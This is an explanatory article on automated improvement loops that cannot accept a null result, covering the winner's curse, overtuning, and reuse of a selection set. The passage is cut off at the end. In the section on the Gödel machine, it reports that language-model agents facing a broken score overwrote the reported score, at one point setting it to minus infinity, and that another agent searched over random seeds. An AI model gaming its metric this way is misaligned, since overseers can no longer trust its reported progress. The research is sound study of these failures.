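# Automated improvement loops that cannot accept a null result

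## What an improvement loop is and what a null result means in it

An improvement loop repeatedly proposes changes to a system, scores them and keeps some of them. The system may be a machine-learning model, a computer program, an AI agent's instructions or a piece of research. Older loops used a search algorithm to propose changes, but many newer ones use a language model, which makes the search wider and means it needs far fewer resources.

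Sometimes no improvement exists, or the loop cannot find one. The correct outcome is then a null result, which means that no proposed change demonstrably improved on the version already in use. Many loops cannot return a null result, so they keep running until some change looks like an improvement, whether or not it is one.

### One loop, step by step

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, published *autoresearch* (2026), a loop small enough to read in one sitting. It gives a coding agent a working script that trains a small language model and lets the agent experiment on the script overnight. The agent may not change prepare.py, which contains the data preparation and scoring code. It may change anything in train.py, including the model's architecture, its size and the training method. Only the human edits program.md, which contains the agent's instructions in plain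 English.

The only measure of success is validation bits per byte. It measures how badly the trained model predicts text it was not trained on, so lower is better. Each training run lasts five minutes regardless of what the agent has changed, which allows about 12 experiments an hour and 100 overnight.

The first run trains the script unchanged to get a baseline. In each later round, the agent reads the code, thinks of a change and edits the script. The edited script is the candidate, and the version currently kept is the incumbent. The agent trains the candidate, reads the score and adds a row to a log with a short description and one of three labels: keep, discard or crash. If the score improved, the candidate becomes the new incumbent. Otherwise the agent restores the incumbent and tries another change.

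The acceptance rule decides whether a candidate replaces the incumbent. Karpathy's is close to greedy acceptance, which keeps the best-scoring candidate whenever its measured gain is above zero. He softens it with a preference for simple code, so a gain of 0.001 that adds twenty ugly lines is probably not worth keeping, but the same gain from deleting code is. This preference helps keep the script simple but does little to prevent accepting candidates that scored better by chance, because the threshold isn't based on how much the score would vary if the agent had changed nothing.

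A version of *autoresearch* adapted to Apple computers keeps Karpathy's wording, with "LOOP FOREVER" above the list of steps and "NEVER STOP" further down. Only the human can end the loop, and the agent may not ask whether it has reached a good point to stop. If it runs out of ideas, it should "think harder", combine earlier near-misses or try something more radical.

The agent can still easily reject a single idea. In one session, whose chart the website Garry's List reproduced, the agent kept 15 of 83 experiments. Each discard is a small null result, and the loop accepts dozens of them a night. But the instructions don't provide for a null result for the whole session, in which the agent concludes that it cannot improve train.py, writes that down and stops.

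The loop does find real improvements when they exist. According to Verdent, a software company, a two-day run of 700 experiments produced 20 changes that together cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a blog overview of the field, adds that the gains carried over to a model twice as deep, which would not have happened if they were due to luck.

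### Three families of loops

The oldest family is automated machine learning, or AutoML, which searches automatically over models and their settings. A human lists the options, for instance three learning rates, three batch sizes and three depths, and an algorithm looks for the best of the 27 combinations. First Break AI's *Autoresearch* (2026) contrasts this with Karpathy's loop, where the agent searches over edits to code and can try ideas that nobody listed. An advantage of the closed list is that a search can exhaust it, and "none of these 27 beats the default" is then a complete answer, apart from measurement error.

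Self-improving agents rewrite their own prompts, tools or code. (Karpathy's agent is not one of them, because it tunes a different and much smaller model (Fortune, 2026).) *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent, as searches through a growing tree. An agent writes a modified copy of itself, the system tests the copy on programming tasks, and promising copies produce further copies. When the computing budget runs out, the system picks one agent from the tree. The original agent is still in the tree, so the system could return it.

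Automated research pipelines take an idea through experiments to a paper. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) can run from screening literature to writing the final draft without human input, or pause for approval at chosen points. Such research may contain a smaller loop. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent tests one hypothesis at a time against the current "champion" and reverts any change that fails to beat it.

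Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) argue in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* that coding agents, AutoML and self-improvement pipelines all select changes on limited evidence. This shared statistical pattern is the reason for treating them together.

### Noise, and how small a gain a test can see

The same code can get different scores on two runs. This is true even in autoresearch, contrary to First Break AI's walkthrough, because the scoring code is fixed but the training before it varies. According to the notes in the Apple version, identical runs differ in speed by 3 to 5%. Under a five-minute limit, a faster run completes more training steps and ends with a different model. Random starting values and the choice of test tasks add more noise. A developer wants to know the true gain, which is the average improvement over the whole population of tasks, but the loop measures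 only the gain on the tasks that happened to be in the test.

Suppose a system passes about half of the 100 tasks in a test. A different 100 tasks of the same kind would typically move the pass rate by about 5 percentage points. This is the standard error, √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, and halving it takes four times as many tasks. If the incumbent and the candidate are each tested on a separate set of 100 tasks, both pass rates have this error, and the standard error of the difference is about 7 points.

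A paired comparison is more precise because it gives both versions the same tasks. If the incumbent passes 48 of 100 tasks and the candidate passes 52, the measured gain is 4 points. If they disagree on only ten tasks, of which the candidate wins seven, the standard error is about 3 points, because the tasks on which they agree cancel out.

Is that gain real? The p-value is the probability of a result at least this good if there were no true gain. In that case each of the ten disagreements is a coin toss, and seven or more heads in ten tosses come up 17% of the time. Researchers conventionally ask for less than 5%. (The 17% is not the probability that the candidate is worthless, which also depends on how often the agent's ideas are any good.)

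The resolution of an evaluation is the smallest true gain it can reliably distinguish from noise. If "reliably" means detecting that gain 80% of the time while accepting a worthless candidate 5% of the time, the resolution is about 2.5 standard errors, or almost 8 points in the example. If a loop's good ideas are worth one or two points each, such a test can barely distinguish them from worthless ones.

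### Three things "nothing improved" can mean

A null result can mean that no better version exists, though a loop can rarely establish this. It can try all 27 combinations in a grid, but not every possible edit to a training script.

A null result can also mean that a better version exists but the agent never proposed it. *research loops and self-improvement* (2026), a solo project on loops like Karpathy's, ran several OpenAI models on the same script, ten times each. The agent built on gpt-5.3-codex mostly adjusted learning rates and did worse than a baseline that picked settings at random. Other agents tried structural changes, and the most effective idea was a deeper model. If the first agent had found no improvement, the result would have reflected the changes it chose to try rather than a lack of possible improvements to the script.

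A null result can also mean that the agent did propose a better version, but the test could not detect the gain. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026) shows how large such a gain can be. Shin had an agent search for better ways to combine 23 forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. The selection set, the data used to decide which candidate to keep, covered 65 quarters. After the search, Shin assembled a held-out set of 36 later quarters, which had played no part in choosing or guiding candidates. The best of three runs had an error 19% below that of a simple average of the forecasts on this held-out set, but the p-value was 0.127. Shin warns that a test on so few quarters has little statistical power.

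The three cases need different responses: stopping, finding another source of ideas, or building a larger test. But the log shows the same column of discards in all three.

### Where the pressure comes in

Greedy acceptance can produce apparent improvements from noise alone. If a series of equally good versions are each scored once with some noise, the second has a one-in-two chance of getting the best score so far, the third has a one-in-three chance, and so on. Over 100 candidates, these chances add up to about four promotions on average. Each is a false promotion, meaning that the candidate replacing the incumbent is no better or is worse. The winning score is also inflated, an effect known as the winner's curse.

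*research loops and self-improvement* ran a similar test, replacing the score with a fixed number plus random noise. Some agents remarked that individual results might be noisy, but none worked out that the metric was broken, and they treated every result as real. The agent built on gpt-5.5 began trying different random seeds, which amounts to searching the noise directly.

Some loops also have rules that keep the agent from stopping on its own. In *Agentic-imodels* (2026), where an agent searches for more interpretable models, an agent that stops is automatically sent the command "Continue." until the user has seen enough, typically after 50 to 200 iterations. Another project called *autoresearch* has the agent change direction when it reaches a plateau, and never stop. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of AI systems' judgement in choosing experiments, reports that its coding agents sometimes quit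 because of a technical fault and sometimes "gave up" for lack of progress, and describes safeguards added to restart them.

Automatically restarting an agent that stops makes engineering sense because agents do quit too early. But the restart treats an agent that gave up after three attempts the same as one that correctly stopped because it had run out of improvements. Some designs set a limit. The loop in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), which builds medical models, ends after a preset number of rounds, and in *Agentic Design of Compositional Descriptors via Autoresearch for Materials Science Applications* (2026) a separate script signals the agent to stop. A limit takes the decision to stop away from the agent, but it does not by itself make "no improvement" an acceptable final result.

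The agent's prompt can also push it away from a null result. Shin asked a narrow question, how to choose two settings of one forecasting method, and told the agent not to combine that method with others. Shin also told it to close the gap to a benchmark, and to try "more radical approaches" if it ran out of ideas. As gains became harder to find, the agents drifted away from the question, and the most successful run ended with a different method. That was useful, but the instructions gave the agent no reason to report that it had found no good way of choosing the settings, which was also a possible answer to Shin's question. The model's training may add an action bias, a tendency to change something when leaving it alone would be right.

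Errors can also enter when a run is reported. Shin's third run logged 46 keeps, the first of which was the baseline, a simple average. The final method beat that baseline by 19% on the selection set, but its error was 9% higher than the baseline's on the held-out set. Anyone who read only the log would have seen 45 improvements. Garry's List captioned Karpathy's chart "Every green dot helped" and added that the agent had correctly discarded every gray one, but one noisy run per candidate is not enough to support either claim.

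In human science, two versions of this are called p-hacking and publication bias. P-hacking means trying several analyses and reporting the one that gives a significant result. Publication bias means that researchers are more likely to write up positive results than null ones, and journals are more likely to publish them. Publication bias depends on what readers reward, and a loop can be subject to the same pressure. If its owner, a journal or a customer rewards only gains, the loop's designer has a reason to build one that always delivers them.

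### The Gödel machine, and what exact checking leaves over

Long before language models, one design treated "no change" as a normal result. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* describes a program, first proposed in 2003, that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after finding a proof that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its code and its goal, and a built-in searcher works systematically through possible proofs. The proof must also show that switching now is better than continuing to search for another rewrite. The code stays the same until the program finds such a proof, so even a year without changes is not a failure.

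The Gödel machine is an ideal, not a practical design. In the *Huxley-Gödel Machine* paper, Wang, Piękos and colleagues note that its reliance on formal proofs makes it hard to use, and that recent self-improving agents use benchmark scores instead. Even a proof that a score will rise doesn't guarantee a real improvement. Wang, Dorchen and Jin analyse agents that change themselves only after proving that some utility will rise, where the utility may be a score on limited data. If such an agent's range of possible models can grow without bound, a series of changes that provably raise the utility can leave it unable to learn tasks it could have learned before.

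Some loops can check their results exactly. A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a formal mathematical proof. It gives the same result each time, so a proof cannot pass by luck, and there is no need for standard errors or p-values. A null result is still ambiguous, because a search can fail either because the theorem is false or because the agent missed the proof. The agent is also still under pressure to return something, which can lead it to prove an easier statement and present it as the one requested.

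An experiment in *research loops and self-improvement* isolates that pressure, though with a deliberately broken score rather than a proof checker. The scoring function returned the same number every time, so neither noise nor an honest edit could earn a "keep". The agents built on gpt-5.5 and gpt-5.3-codex often noticed the fault and tried to repair it. Eventually both began overwriting the reported score, which the loop accepted as an improvement. The gpt-5.3-codex agent lowered the score gradually, while the gpt-5.5 agent set it to zero, then to negative values and finally to minus infinity. The gpt-5.5 agent then went back to ordinary experiments and noted that no change could improve the score any further.

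## Why the best-scoring candidate looks better than it is

Suppose an agent writes four new versions of a prompt, all exactly as good as the current one, and the loop tests each on 16 tasks. Each version's result differs from the current prompt's on about one task in ten, and these differences are as likely to be wins as losses. How good will the best of the four look?

On a single task, the candidate's result minus the incumbent's is +1, −1 or 0, and the variance of that difference is 0.1. Averaging over 16 tasks divides the variance by 16, so the standard error of each measured gain is √(0.1 / 16) = 0.079, or 7.9 percentage points. The expected gain is zero for a candidate picked in advance, but the loop picks the highest of the four. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest measured gain is on average 1.03 standard errors above zero. Luck alone makes the best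 candidate appear to gain about 8 points on average.

The winning candidate's score is biased upward, even though each candidate's score is unbiased on its own, because a candidate is more likely to win if its error is in its favour. This is the simplest form of the winner's curse. The overstatement is the gain measured on the selection set minus the gain on the held-out set.

A larger test reduces the problem. With 256 tasks, the standard error falls to 2 points, and the best of four candidates appears to gain 2 points. Testing more candidates makes the problem worse. The highest of 16 measured gains lies 1.77 standard errors above zero, so the best of 16 candidates on 16 tasks appears to gain 14 points.

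With 16 tasks, one extra pass raises the score by 6.25 points, which is enough for greedy acceptance. At least one of the four worthless candidates will pass more tasks than the incumbent about 80% of the time, so the loop reaches the correct outcome for this round, a null result, only about 20% of the time.

### The optimizer's curse

The same argument applies beyond prompts and language models. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gives the general result for decision analysis. Suppose a company estimates the value of several projects and funds the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the company should expect the chosen project to be worth less than its estimate. With three equally good projects, the expected shortfall is 0.85 times the standard deviation of an estimate's error.

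The shortfall shrinks if the options really differ, because the best one then often wins on merit, but a loop can still overstate the gain from the right candidate. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes a simulation error that made the shortfall in this case look too small. If the true values of three options lie one standard deviation apart, the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time, and the expected shortfall is 0.54 standard deviations, not the 0.22 originally reported.

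The standard remedy is to assume some typical spread of true values and pull each estimate back towards the average, more strongly when the estimates are noisier. Smith and Winkler did this with a hierarchical Bayesian analysis. (A statistician's blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), recalls a paper by its author that took a similar approach a year later and collected three citations in 20 years.)

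### Shared and individual errors

Unlike the four errors in the opening example, the errors in a real loop are not independent, because all the candidates are compared with the same incumbent on the same tasks. If the incumbent happens to do badly on those tasks, every candidate looks better than it is.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, built a model of one round that allows for this. In their model, a candidate's measured gain is the sum of three parts:

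- its true gain, which varies from candidate to candidate with a spread (standard deviation) of s
- a shared error, which is the same for every candidate in the round
- an individual error, with a standard deviation of e

The measured gains of the candidates then have a spread of √(s² + e²). The winner leads the average candidate by κ times that spread, where κ is 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16. Only a fraction of this lead is real, namely s² / (s² + e²). (Animal breeders use the same reasoning to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage will appear in their offspring.) The rest is luck, and multiplying it out gives Hu and Tang's formula in a slightly rearranged form:

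overstatement = κ × e² / √(s² + e²)

The shared error does not appear in the formula. It moves all the candidates' scores up or down together, so it doesn't affect which one wins, and it averages out to zero if the tasks are fresh.

In Hu and Tang's experiments, roughly half of the noise was individual. If the same share holds in the opening example, e is about 5.6 points instead of 7.9, and the score of the best of four worthless candidates on 16 tasks would be overstated by almost 6 points instead of 8.

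If the candidates do differ, with a true spread of 7 points, the winner leads the average candidate by about 9 points, of which more than 5 are real. If the true spread is only 0.6 points, the winner leads by about 6 points, and about 1% of that lead is real. The winner's curse is therefore worst when the candidates are almost equally good. That is also when it matters least which one the loop picks, but it still matters a great deal whether the loop should have picked any of them.

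### What acceptance adds

The formula applies to the best-scoring candidate of a round whether or not the loop keeps it. The improvements in a loop's log also had to beat the incumbent, and this second selection adds more bias.

Hu and Tang show this with a single candidate, so the effect can't come from picking the best of several. Suppose the candidate makes the system worse by exactly one standard error, or 7.9 points in the opening example. Over many tests, its average measured change would be correct. But greedy acceptance keeps it only when luck adds more than 7.9 points to its score, which happens 16% of the time. In those cases, luck adds 1.53 standard errors on average, or about 12 points, so the log records an average gain of about 4 points for a change that lowers the true score by almost 8.

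The shared error also matters at this stage. It averages zero over all rounds, but not over the rounds in which the loop accepts a candidate, because the loop accepts more often when the incumbent scored low by chance.

Hu and Tang compared the model with the first round of ordinary greedy loops, where the selection set is still fresh. With 16 tasks, the measured gains of accepted candidates were too high by an average of 9.1 points. The model's estimate was 9.0 points when it took acceptance into account and 6.0 when it didn't. The comparison covered 21 accepted candidates in four settings, and the close match holds only on average. In individual settings, the model was off by 2 to 6 points.

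### How a loop can get worse while reporting gains

If most proposals are harmful, these errors can accumulate. Suppose every candidate beats the incumbent on 4% of tasks and loses on 6%, so each is truly 2 points worse. Suppose also that the loop writes four candidates per round, that their errors are independent, and that it draws 16 fresh tasks each round.

At least one candidate will beat the incumbent in about two rounds out of three, and each acceptance makes the system 2 points worse. If the proposals stay equally bad, after 20 rounds the log will list about 13 improvements of at least 6 points each, but the system will be about 27 points worse than at the start.

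More candidates per round speed up the decline. With 16, the loop accepts a harmful change in almost every round. A larger test slows the decline, but with four candidates and 256 tasks, the loop still accepts a harmful change in more than 40% of rounds, because a 2-point loss is only about one standard error on a test of that size.

Hu and Tang prove the general version of this result for loops in which every candidate is equally harmful and every round uses fresh tasks. Most loops instead reuse one selection set, which changes what happens in later rounds. Their preregistered runs also reused one set, and the decline they had predicted on one task did not appear.

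### How often a rewrite really helps

Whether the proposals in real loops are mostly harmful is an empirical question. To answer it, Hu and Tang used oracle runs, in which they scored every candidate on 600 held-out items that the loop itself never saw. Language models from the Qwen family rewrote their own instructions for three tasks:

- TREC, sorting questions into 50 types by the kind of answer they ask for
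- Banking77, matching a bank customer's message to one of 77 intents
- GSM8K, solving grade-school maths problems

Each run began with a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." In every round, the model received the current instruction, a description of the task and four of its mistakes, and then wrote four rewrites of the instruction. The loop kept the best rewrite if it beat the current instruction on 256 selection items.

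The table gives the share of rewrites that improved on the incumbent and their average effect in points, both measured on the held-out items. The sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Model | Task | First round: better | First round: average | Later rounds: better | Later rounds: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | TREC | 100% | +6.8 | 8% | −13.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Banking77 | 0% | −11.5 | 4% | −10.0 |
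| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | GSM8K | 0% | −7.7 | 39% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | TREC | 100% | +4.9 | 15% | −7.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | Banking77 | 25% | −0.3 | 38% | −0.2 |
| Qwen3.5, 4B | TREC | 100% | +25.9 | 7% | −9.8 |
| Qwen3.5, 4B | Banking77 | 100% | +14.0 | 20% | −1.0 |

The first rewrite often helped, because almost any detailed instruction for TREC is better than "Classify the question." After that, only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the incumbent, and the average effect was negative in every setting. Hu and Tang also had a 14B model write the instructions for the 1.5B model, with similar results.

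Even these percentages are too high, because the held-out measurements have standard errors of 1.5 to 2 points and some of the small "improvements" are noise too. In rounds 11 to 20 of the main runs, 16% of rewrites scored above the incumbent on the held-out items, but only 2.3% did so by more than 1.8 points.

Hu and Tang used the same data to measure how much of a winner's lead is real. They repeatedly set aside a small part of the held-out items as a pretend selection set, used it to pick each round's best candidate, and scored that candidate again on the remaining items. With 16 items in the set, 1 to 51% of the winner's lead over the average candidate survived, depending on the model and task. Across nine settings and sets of 8 to 256 items, the model's prediction of the surviving share was off by about 6 percentage points on average.

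A candidate can be better than the others and still be worse than the incumbent. On TREC, the 1.5B model's later rewrites differed widely in quality, so the winner was often truly the best of the four. But the average rewrite was 13.5 points worse than the incumbent, so even the best of four would usually still be worse than the incumbent.

Hu and Tang replayed single decisions on fresh items and found the losses that the model predicts. With 16 items, the average greedy decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points, and 58% of the accepted changes were harmful. With 128 items, the average decision raised accuracy by 0.50 points. The candidates came from only a few runs, so these figures are rough.

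The models tested here were small and rewrote short instructions, not code, so these results may not fully apply to stronger agents. A frontier model may well propose good changes more often. Karpathy's agent, for example, found changes whose gains carried over to a larger model. But the Qwen3.5-4B results are some evidence that a capable model runs out of easy improvements sooner. Its first rewrites gained far more than those of the older models, and then only 7% of its later rewrites on TREC helped. Once an agent has used up the easy improvements, most of its remaining ideas may be harmful, even if it was good at finding the first ones.

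### The same effect in AutoML

AutoML researchers faced this problem long before language models could write candidates. Their candidates are usually hyperparameters, which are settings the developer fixes before training, such as the learning rate. Andrew Ng warned in 1997 against simply choosing the model with the lowest validation error, and *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) gave the first full account of the problem.

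Cawley and Talbot generated 1,000 small datasets of 64 examples from a known source, so that they could calculate the true error of any model. On each dataset, they tuned a classifier's hyperparameters to lower its cross-validation error. Cross-validation splits the data into parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the others. The cross-validation error fell throughout the search. The true error fell for about 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise, because the search was now fitting random quirks of each sample.

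They concluded that noise in a selection score matters at least as much as bias. A score that is too optimistic by the same amount for every candidate still ranks them correctly, but a very noisy score can lead to a bad choice even if it is right on average.

They then compared two versions of a classifier on 13 benchmark datasets. The simple version had one setting for all the input features, and the flexible version had a separate setting for each feature. The flexible version could reproduce the simple one exactly, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse. It usually had the better selection score, but on test data it was significantly better for only one dataset and significantly worse for most. With more settings to tune, the search had more ways to find a combination that scored well by chance. On a heart disease dataset, the flexible version had a selection score of 37.0 (lower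 is better) and a test error of 22.8%, while the simple version had a selection score of 42.6 and a test error of 16.7%.

The same effect can distort published comparisons. Some researchers chose hyperparameters once, using all the data, and then estimated the model's error by cross-validation with those settings fixed. Cawley and Talbot found that this shortcut made the error look smaller on all 13 datasets, by up to 1.2 points. This bias was often about as large as the difference between competing algorithms.

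### How common overtuning is

An inflated score doesn't make the system worse if the loop still picked the best candidate. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, 2025) therefore separate two quantities. Meta-overfitting is the gap between the final choice's validation error and its true error. Overtuning is how far the final choice's true error exceeds the lowest true error among the earlier incumbents.

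Suppose the first candidate has a validation error of 0.30 and a true error of 0.40, and the second has a validation error of 0.20 and a true error of 0.35. Both validation errors are lower than the true errors, so there is meta-overfitting. But the second candidate also has the lower true error, so switching to it was right and there is no overtuning.

Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven large collections of tuning runs. They expressed overtuning as a fraction of the largest true improvement that any incumbent had achieved. About 60% of runs showed no overtuning, and 70% lost less than a tenth of that improvement. In about 10% of runs the fraction was above 1, so the tuned configuration was worse than the default or the first one tried.

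These figures exclude the runs that most closely match a loop that should return a null result. Dividing by the largest improvement makes no sense if there was hardly any improvement, so Schneider and colleagues left out the 38.5% of runs in which it was below 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. In those runs, no incumbent was noticeably better than the starting point. The 10% therefore comes only from runs in which there was an improvement to find.

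The rate also varied widely between collections. One had almost no overtuning, but in two others it affected more than half of the runs and was severe in more than 15%. In the collection that Schneider and colleagues studied most closely, using 5,000 examples instead of 500 roughly halved the odds of overtuning. Flexible models were more prone to it than simple ones, which fits Cawley and Talbot's result. Longer searches also raised the odds, although the effect levelled off.

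### When the effect is small

Several recent AutoML studies found very little inflation in the best candidate's score. In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) audited their own tool, Orcetra, which had come first on 57% of 513 datasets against two established rivals. Orcetra had scored every candidate on the test data and reported the best result, so its published score was the highest of several dozen noisy ones. The measured inflation reached only 0.27 percentage points of accuracy, about a fifth of what a standard bound that ignores shared errors suggested. Candidates tested on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, so most of the noise was shared and cancelled out when their scores were compared.

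When Zhang and Zhao corrected the procedure, Orcetra's win rate on the datasets they reran fell from 59% to 34%. The selection rule accounted for only 4.8 points of this drop. Most of the rest occurred because Orcetra had been running for about twice its official computing time limit.

In *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026), validation and test results also improved together over 200 rounds of search. On one of its two benchmarks, validation results stopped improving when test results did, which the paper attributes to a limited set of options.

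Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) ran the largest test of this kind, training 36,000 models for *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. In each run they tried 30 random configurations, chose the best by validation score and the best by test score, and compared the two on the test set. Choosing by test score inflated the result significantly on all five benchmarks, but usually by less than the ordinary variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, an image benchmark, both methods picked the same configuration almost half the time.

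Hu and Tang's formula explains why these results differ so much from those of the prompt-rewriting loops. Hyperparameter searches often compare configurations that differ greatly in quality, since a bad learning rate can ruin a model, so the true spread s is large. They also tend to test on hundreds or thousands of examples, which makes the error e small. A loop that compares similar rewrites on 16 tasks has a small s and a large e. In an AutoML search, e also grows when there is little data, and s shrinks once the search has found the good region and is choosing among near-equals.

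Fregonara and colleagues also found that tuning every model on the test set barely changed their ranking. This is reassuring for a benchmark, where every competitor can get a similar boost, but less so for an improvement loop, which measures progress from a starting version that was not selected for its score and so got no boost. The inflation is smaller than the variation between runs, but that doesn't help much if the gains the loop is looking for are also that small.

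## What happens when the same test set is reused round after round

The arithmetic so far assumed fresh tasks. Over dozens of rounds on a single selection set, two more errors appear. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) distinguish both from the winner's curse in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* The first is repeated testing, which gives worthless candidates a new chance to win in every round. The second is adaptive reuse, in which earlier scores shape later candidates and the loop then tests those candidates on the same tasks. Fresh tasks in every round would prevent adaptive reuse but not repeated testing.

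### Repeated testing and stopping at the first success

Suppose a loop has a stricter rule than greedy acceptance, and a round with no real improvement ends in a false promotion only 5% of the time. If the rounds are independent and there is no real improvement to find, the chance of at least one false promotion is 64% over 20 rounds (1 − 0.95^20) and 99% over 100. Under these conditions, a loop that stops only when it succeeds will eventually stop on a false promotion, after 20 rounds on average. Its final result will have passed a 5% test, and the earlier rounds will look like ordinary failed attempts.

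Repeated checks can also produce a false positive within a single comparison. A developer might test a worthless candidate on more and more tasks, check the result after each batch and stop as soon as the difference looks significant. With ten evenly spaced checks, a conventional two-sided 5% test gives a false positive about 19% of the time.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted chance of a false promotion by the number of tests. Keeping the chance of any false promotion in 100 rounds to 5% means allowing each round a 0.05% chance. The candidate must then win by 3.3 standard errors instead of 1.6, and the smallest improvement the test can reliably detect grows from about 2.5 to 4.1 standard errors. Detecting improvements as small as before takes almost three times as many tasks.

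False promotions can be common without doing much damage. Sun and colleagues ran a greedy loop for 200 rounds, in which a language model proposed up to eight changes per round to a program that predicts forest types. With 2,000 selection items, 75 of about 390 promotions in 30 runs brought no gain on a held-out set of 50,000. Accuracy still rose by 7.0 points on average, and the final overstatement was only 0.4 points. With 10,000 selection items, false promotions were almost as common (71), probably because greedy acceptance still chooses between near-equal candidates by luck, but the overstatement fell to 0.15 points.

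### Candidates shaped by earlier scores

The Bonferroni correction works if the developer fixes the candidates before seeing any scores. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) points out that such corrections no longer apply when the choice of candidates depends on earlier results from the same data.

As an extreme example, suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions and a coin toss decided each correct answer, so no system can truly do better than 50%. A loop submits 101 lists of random guesses and gets their scores. It flips every answer in the lists that scored below 50, so the lists now average about 54 correct answers. Then it answers each question by a majority vote of the lists.

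The best single list scores about 64, but the vote scores about 79 because it combines the small lucky advantages of all the lists. A Bonferroni correction for 102 tests would require 67 correct answers, so the vote passes easily, even though it would still be right only half the time on new questions. An agent that merges many edits, each of which seemed to help slightly on the same tasks, does something similar, though less efficiently.

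Statisticians know a version of this as Freedman's paradox. An analyst picks the variables that seem related to an outcome, then fits a regression to the same data using only those variables. The regression shows significant relationships even if none exist.

### How much a test set can answer

*Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) examines how many questions an analyst can answer accurately from one dataset. Each question asks for an average over the whole population, such as the share of tasks that a given program would pass. If the analyst fixes the questions in advance, the number answerable from n items grows exponentially with n. If each question may depend on earlier answers, no efficient method can guarantee accurate answers to more than about n³ questions, under a standard assumption from cryptography. *Interactive Fingerprinting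 Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered this limit to about n². It cannot go much lower, because *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork et al., 2014) had already given an efficient method for about n² questions.

Hardt and Ullman's proof uses an analyst whose questions gradually reveal which items are in the hidden sample. After about n² questions, the analyst can identify one item and exclude it from later questions. Once the analyst knows almost all the items, it can easily find a question on which the sample gives a badly wrong answer. This analyst knows the population and, unlike an ordinary improvement loop, is trying to break the test. The result therefore limits what anyone can guarantee, but it doesn't predict how much a typical loop will overfit.

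One way to bound the chance of an error is to limit how much information the loop gets from the test set. Dwork and colleagues show that if all of this information fits into k bits, there are at most 2^k possible histories. For any one history, the next candidate is fixed, so an ordinary test of that candidate is valid. The chance of an error is then at most 2^k times the chance for a single test.

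In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) apply this to a loop where the only feedback is whether each new model beat the best so far. The loop tests at most 50 models and stops after seven improvements, counting the first model as one. With 5,000 selection items, there is 95% confidence that the final model's measured accuracy is within 4.7 percentage points of its true accuracy. The same formula gives 21 points for 256 items and 83 points for 16, and the 83-point bound is too loose to be useful.

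### The preregistered runs

Hu and Tang measured what actually happens on small sets. Before their main study began, Hu and Tang fixed five hypotheses and the design in a written plan. They combined four pairings of model and task with nine versions of the loop and ran each combination with eight random seeds, for 288 runs of 20 rounds. Three versions used greedy acceptance with 16, 64 or 256 selection items, and the other six used stricter rules. (They wrote the analysis script ten minutes after the runs had started.)

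In the exploratory runs, the mistakes shown to the model came from the selection set, so a larger set also gave the model more varied examples. The main study fixed this flaw by drawing the mistakes from a separate pool, so only the evaluation changed.

The table shows the greedy loops' final results in points. The gap is the final instruction's score on the selection set minus its held-out accuracy. It differs from the overstatement because the starting instruction may also have scored too high or too low on the selection set.

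| Model and task | Gap, 16 items | Gap, 64 | Gap, 256 | Held-out gain, 16 items | Gain, 64 | Gain, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | +13.7 | +18.5 | +24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | +14.0 | +19.8 | +20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | +1.5 | −1.1 | +3.1 |

The prediction that a larger selection set would shrink the gap held up best. The gap was 13 to 20 points with 16 items and 1 to 5 points with 256. The reduction was significant in three settings and narrowly missed significance on Banking77 (p = 0.058). With 16 items, the gap was still 14 to 22 points when a stronger 14B model wrote the instructions for the 1.5B model.

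Hu and Tang also predicted that larger sets would produce better systems. This was true on TREC but not on GSM8K, where the difference of 1.6 points was well within the noise.

The other three hypotheses failed. Hu and Tang had expected greedy loops with 16 items to make the system worse on Banking77, as they had in the exploratory runs. Four of the eight runs did lose accuracy, but the average loss was only 0.6 points. Selection scores rose by 12.5 points, so they indicated a large improvement when the true result was close to null. Hu and Tang had also expected two stricter acceptance rules to beat greedy acceptance, but with 16 items the loops using them ended about 2 points lower on average, which is within the noise.

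These gaps arose even though the selection set could affect later candidates only through the choice of which version to keep. Each round had five possible outcomes (keeping one of four candidates or making no change), so 20 rounds can carry up to 46 bits of information. A pass-or-fail record on 16 items contains only 16 bits, so hiding the scores from the model is not enough to prevent these gaps when the set is this small.

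### Competent starts and two prompt optimizers

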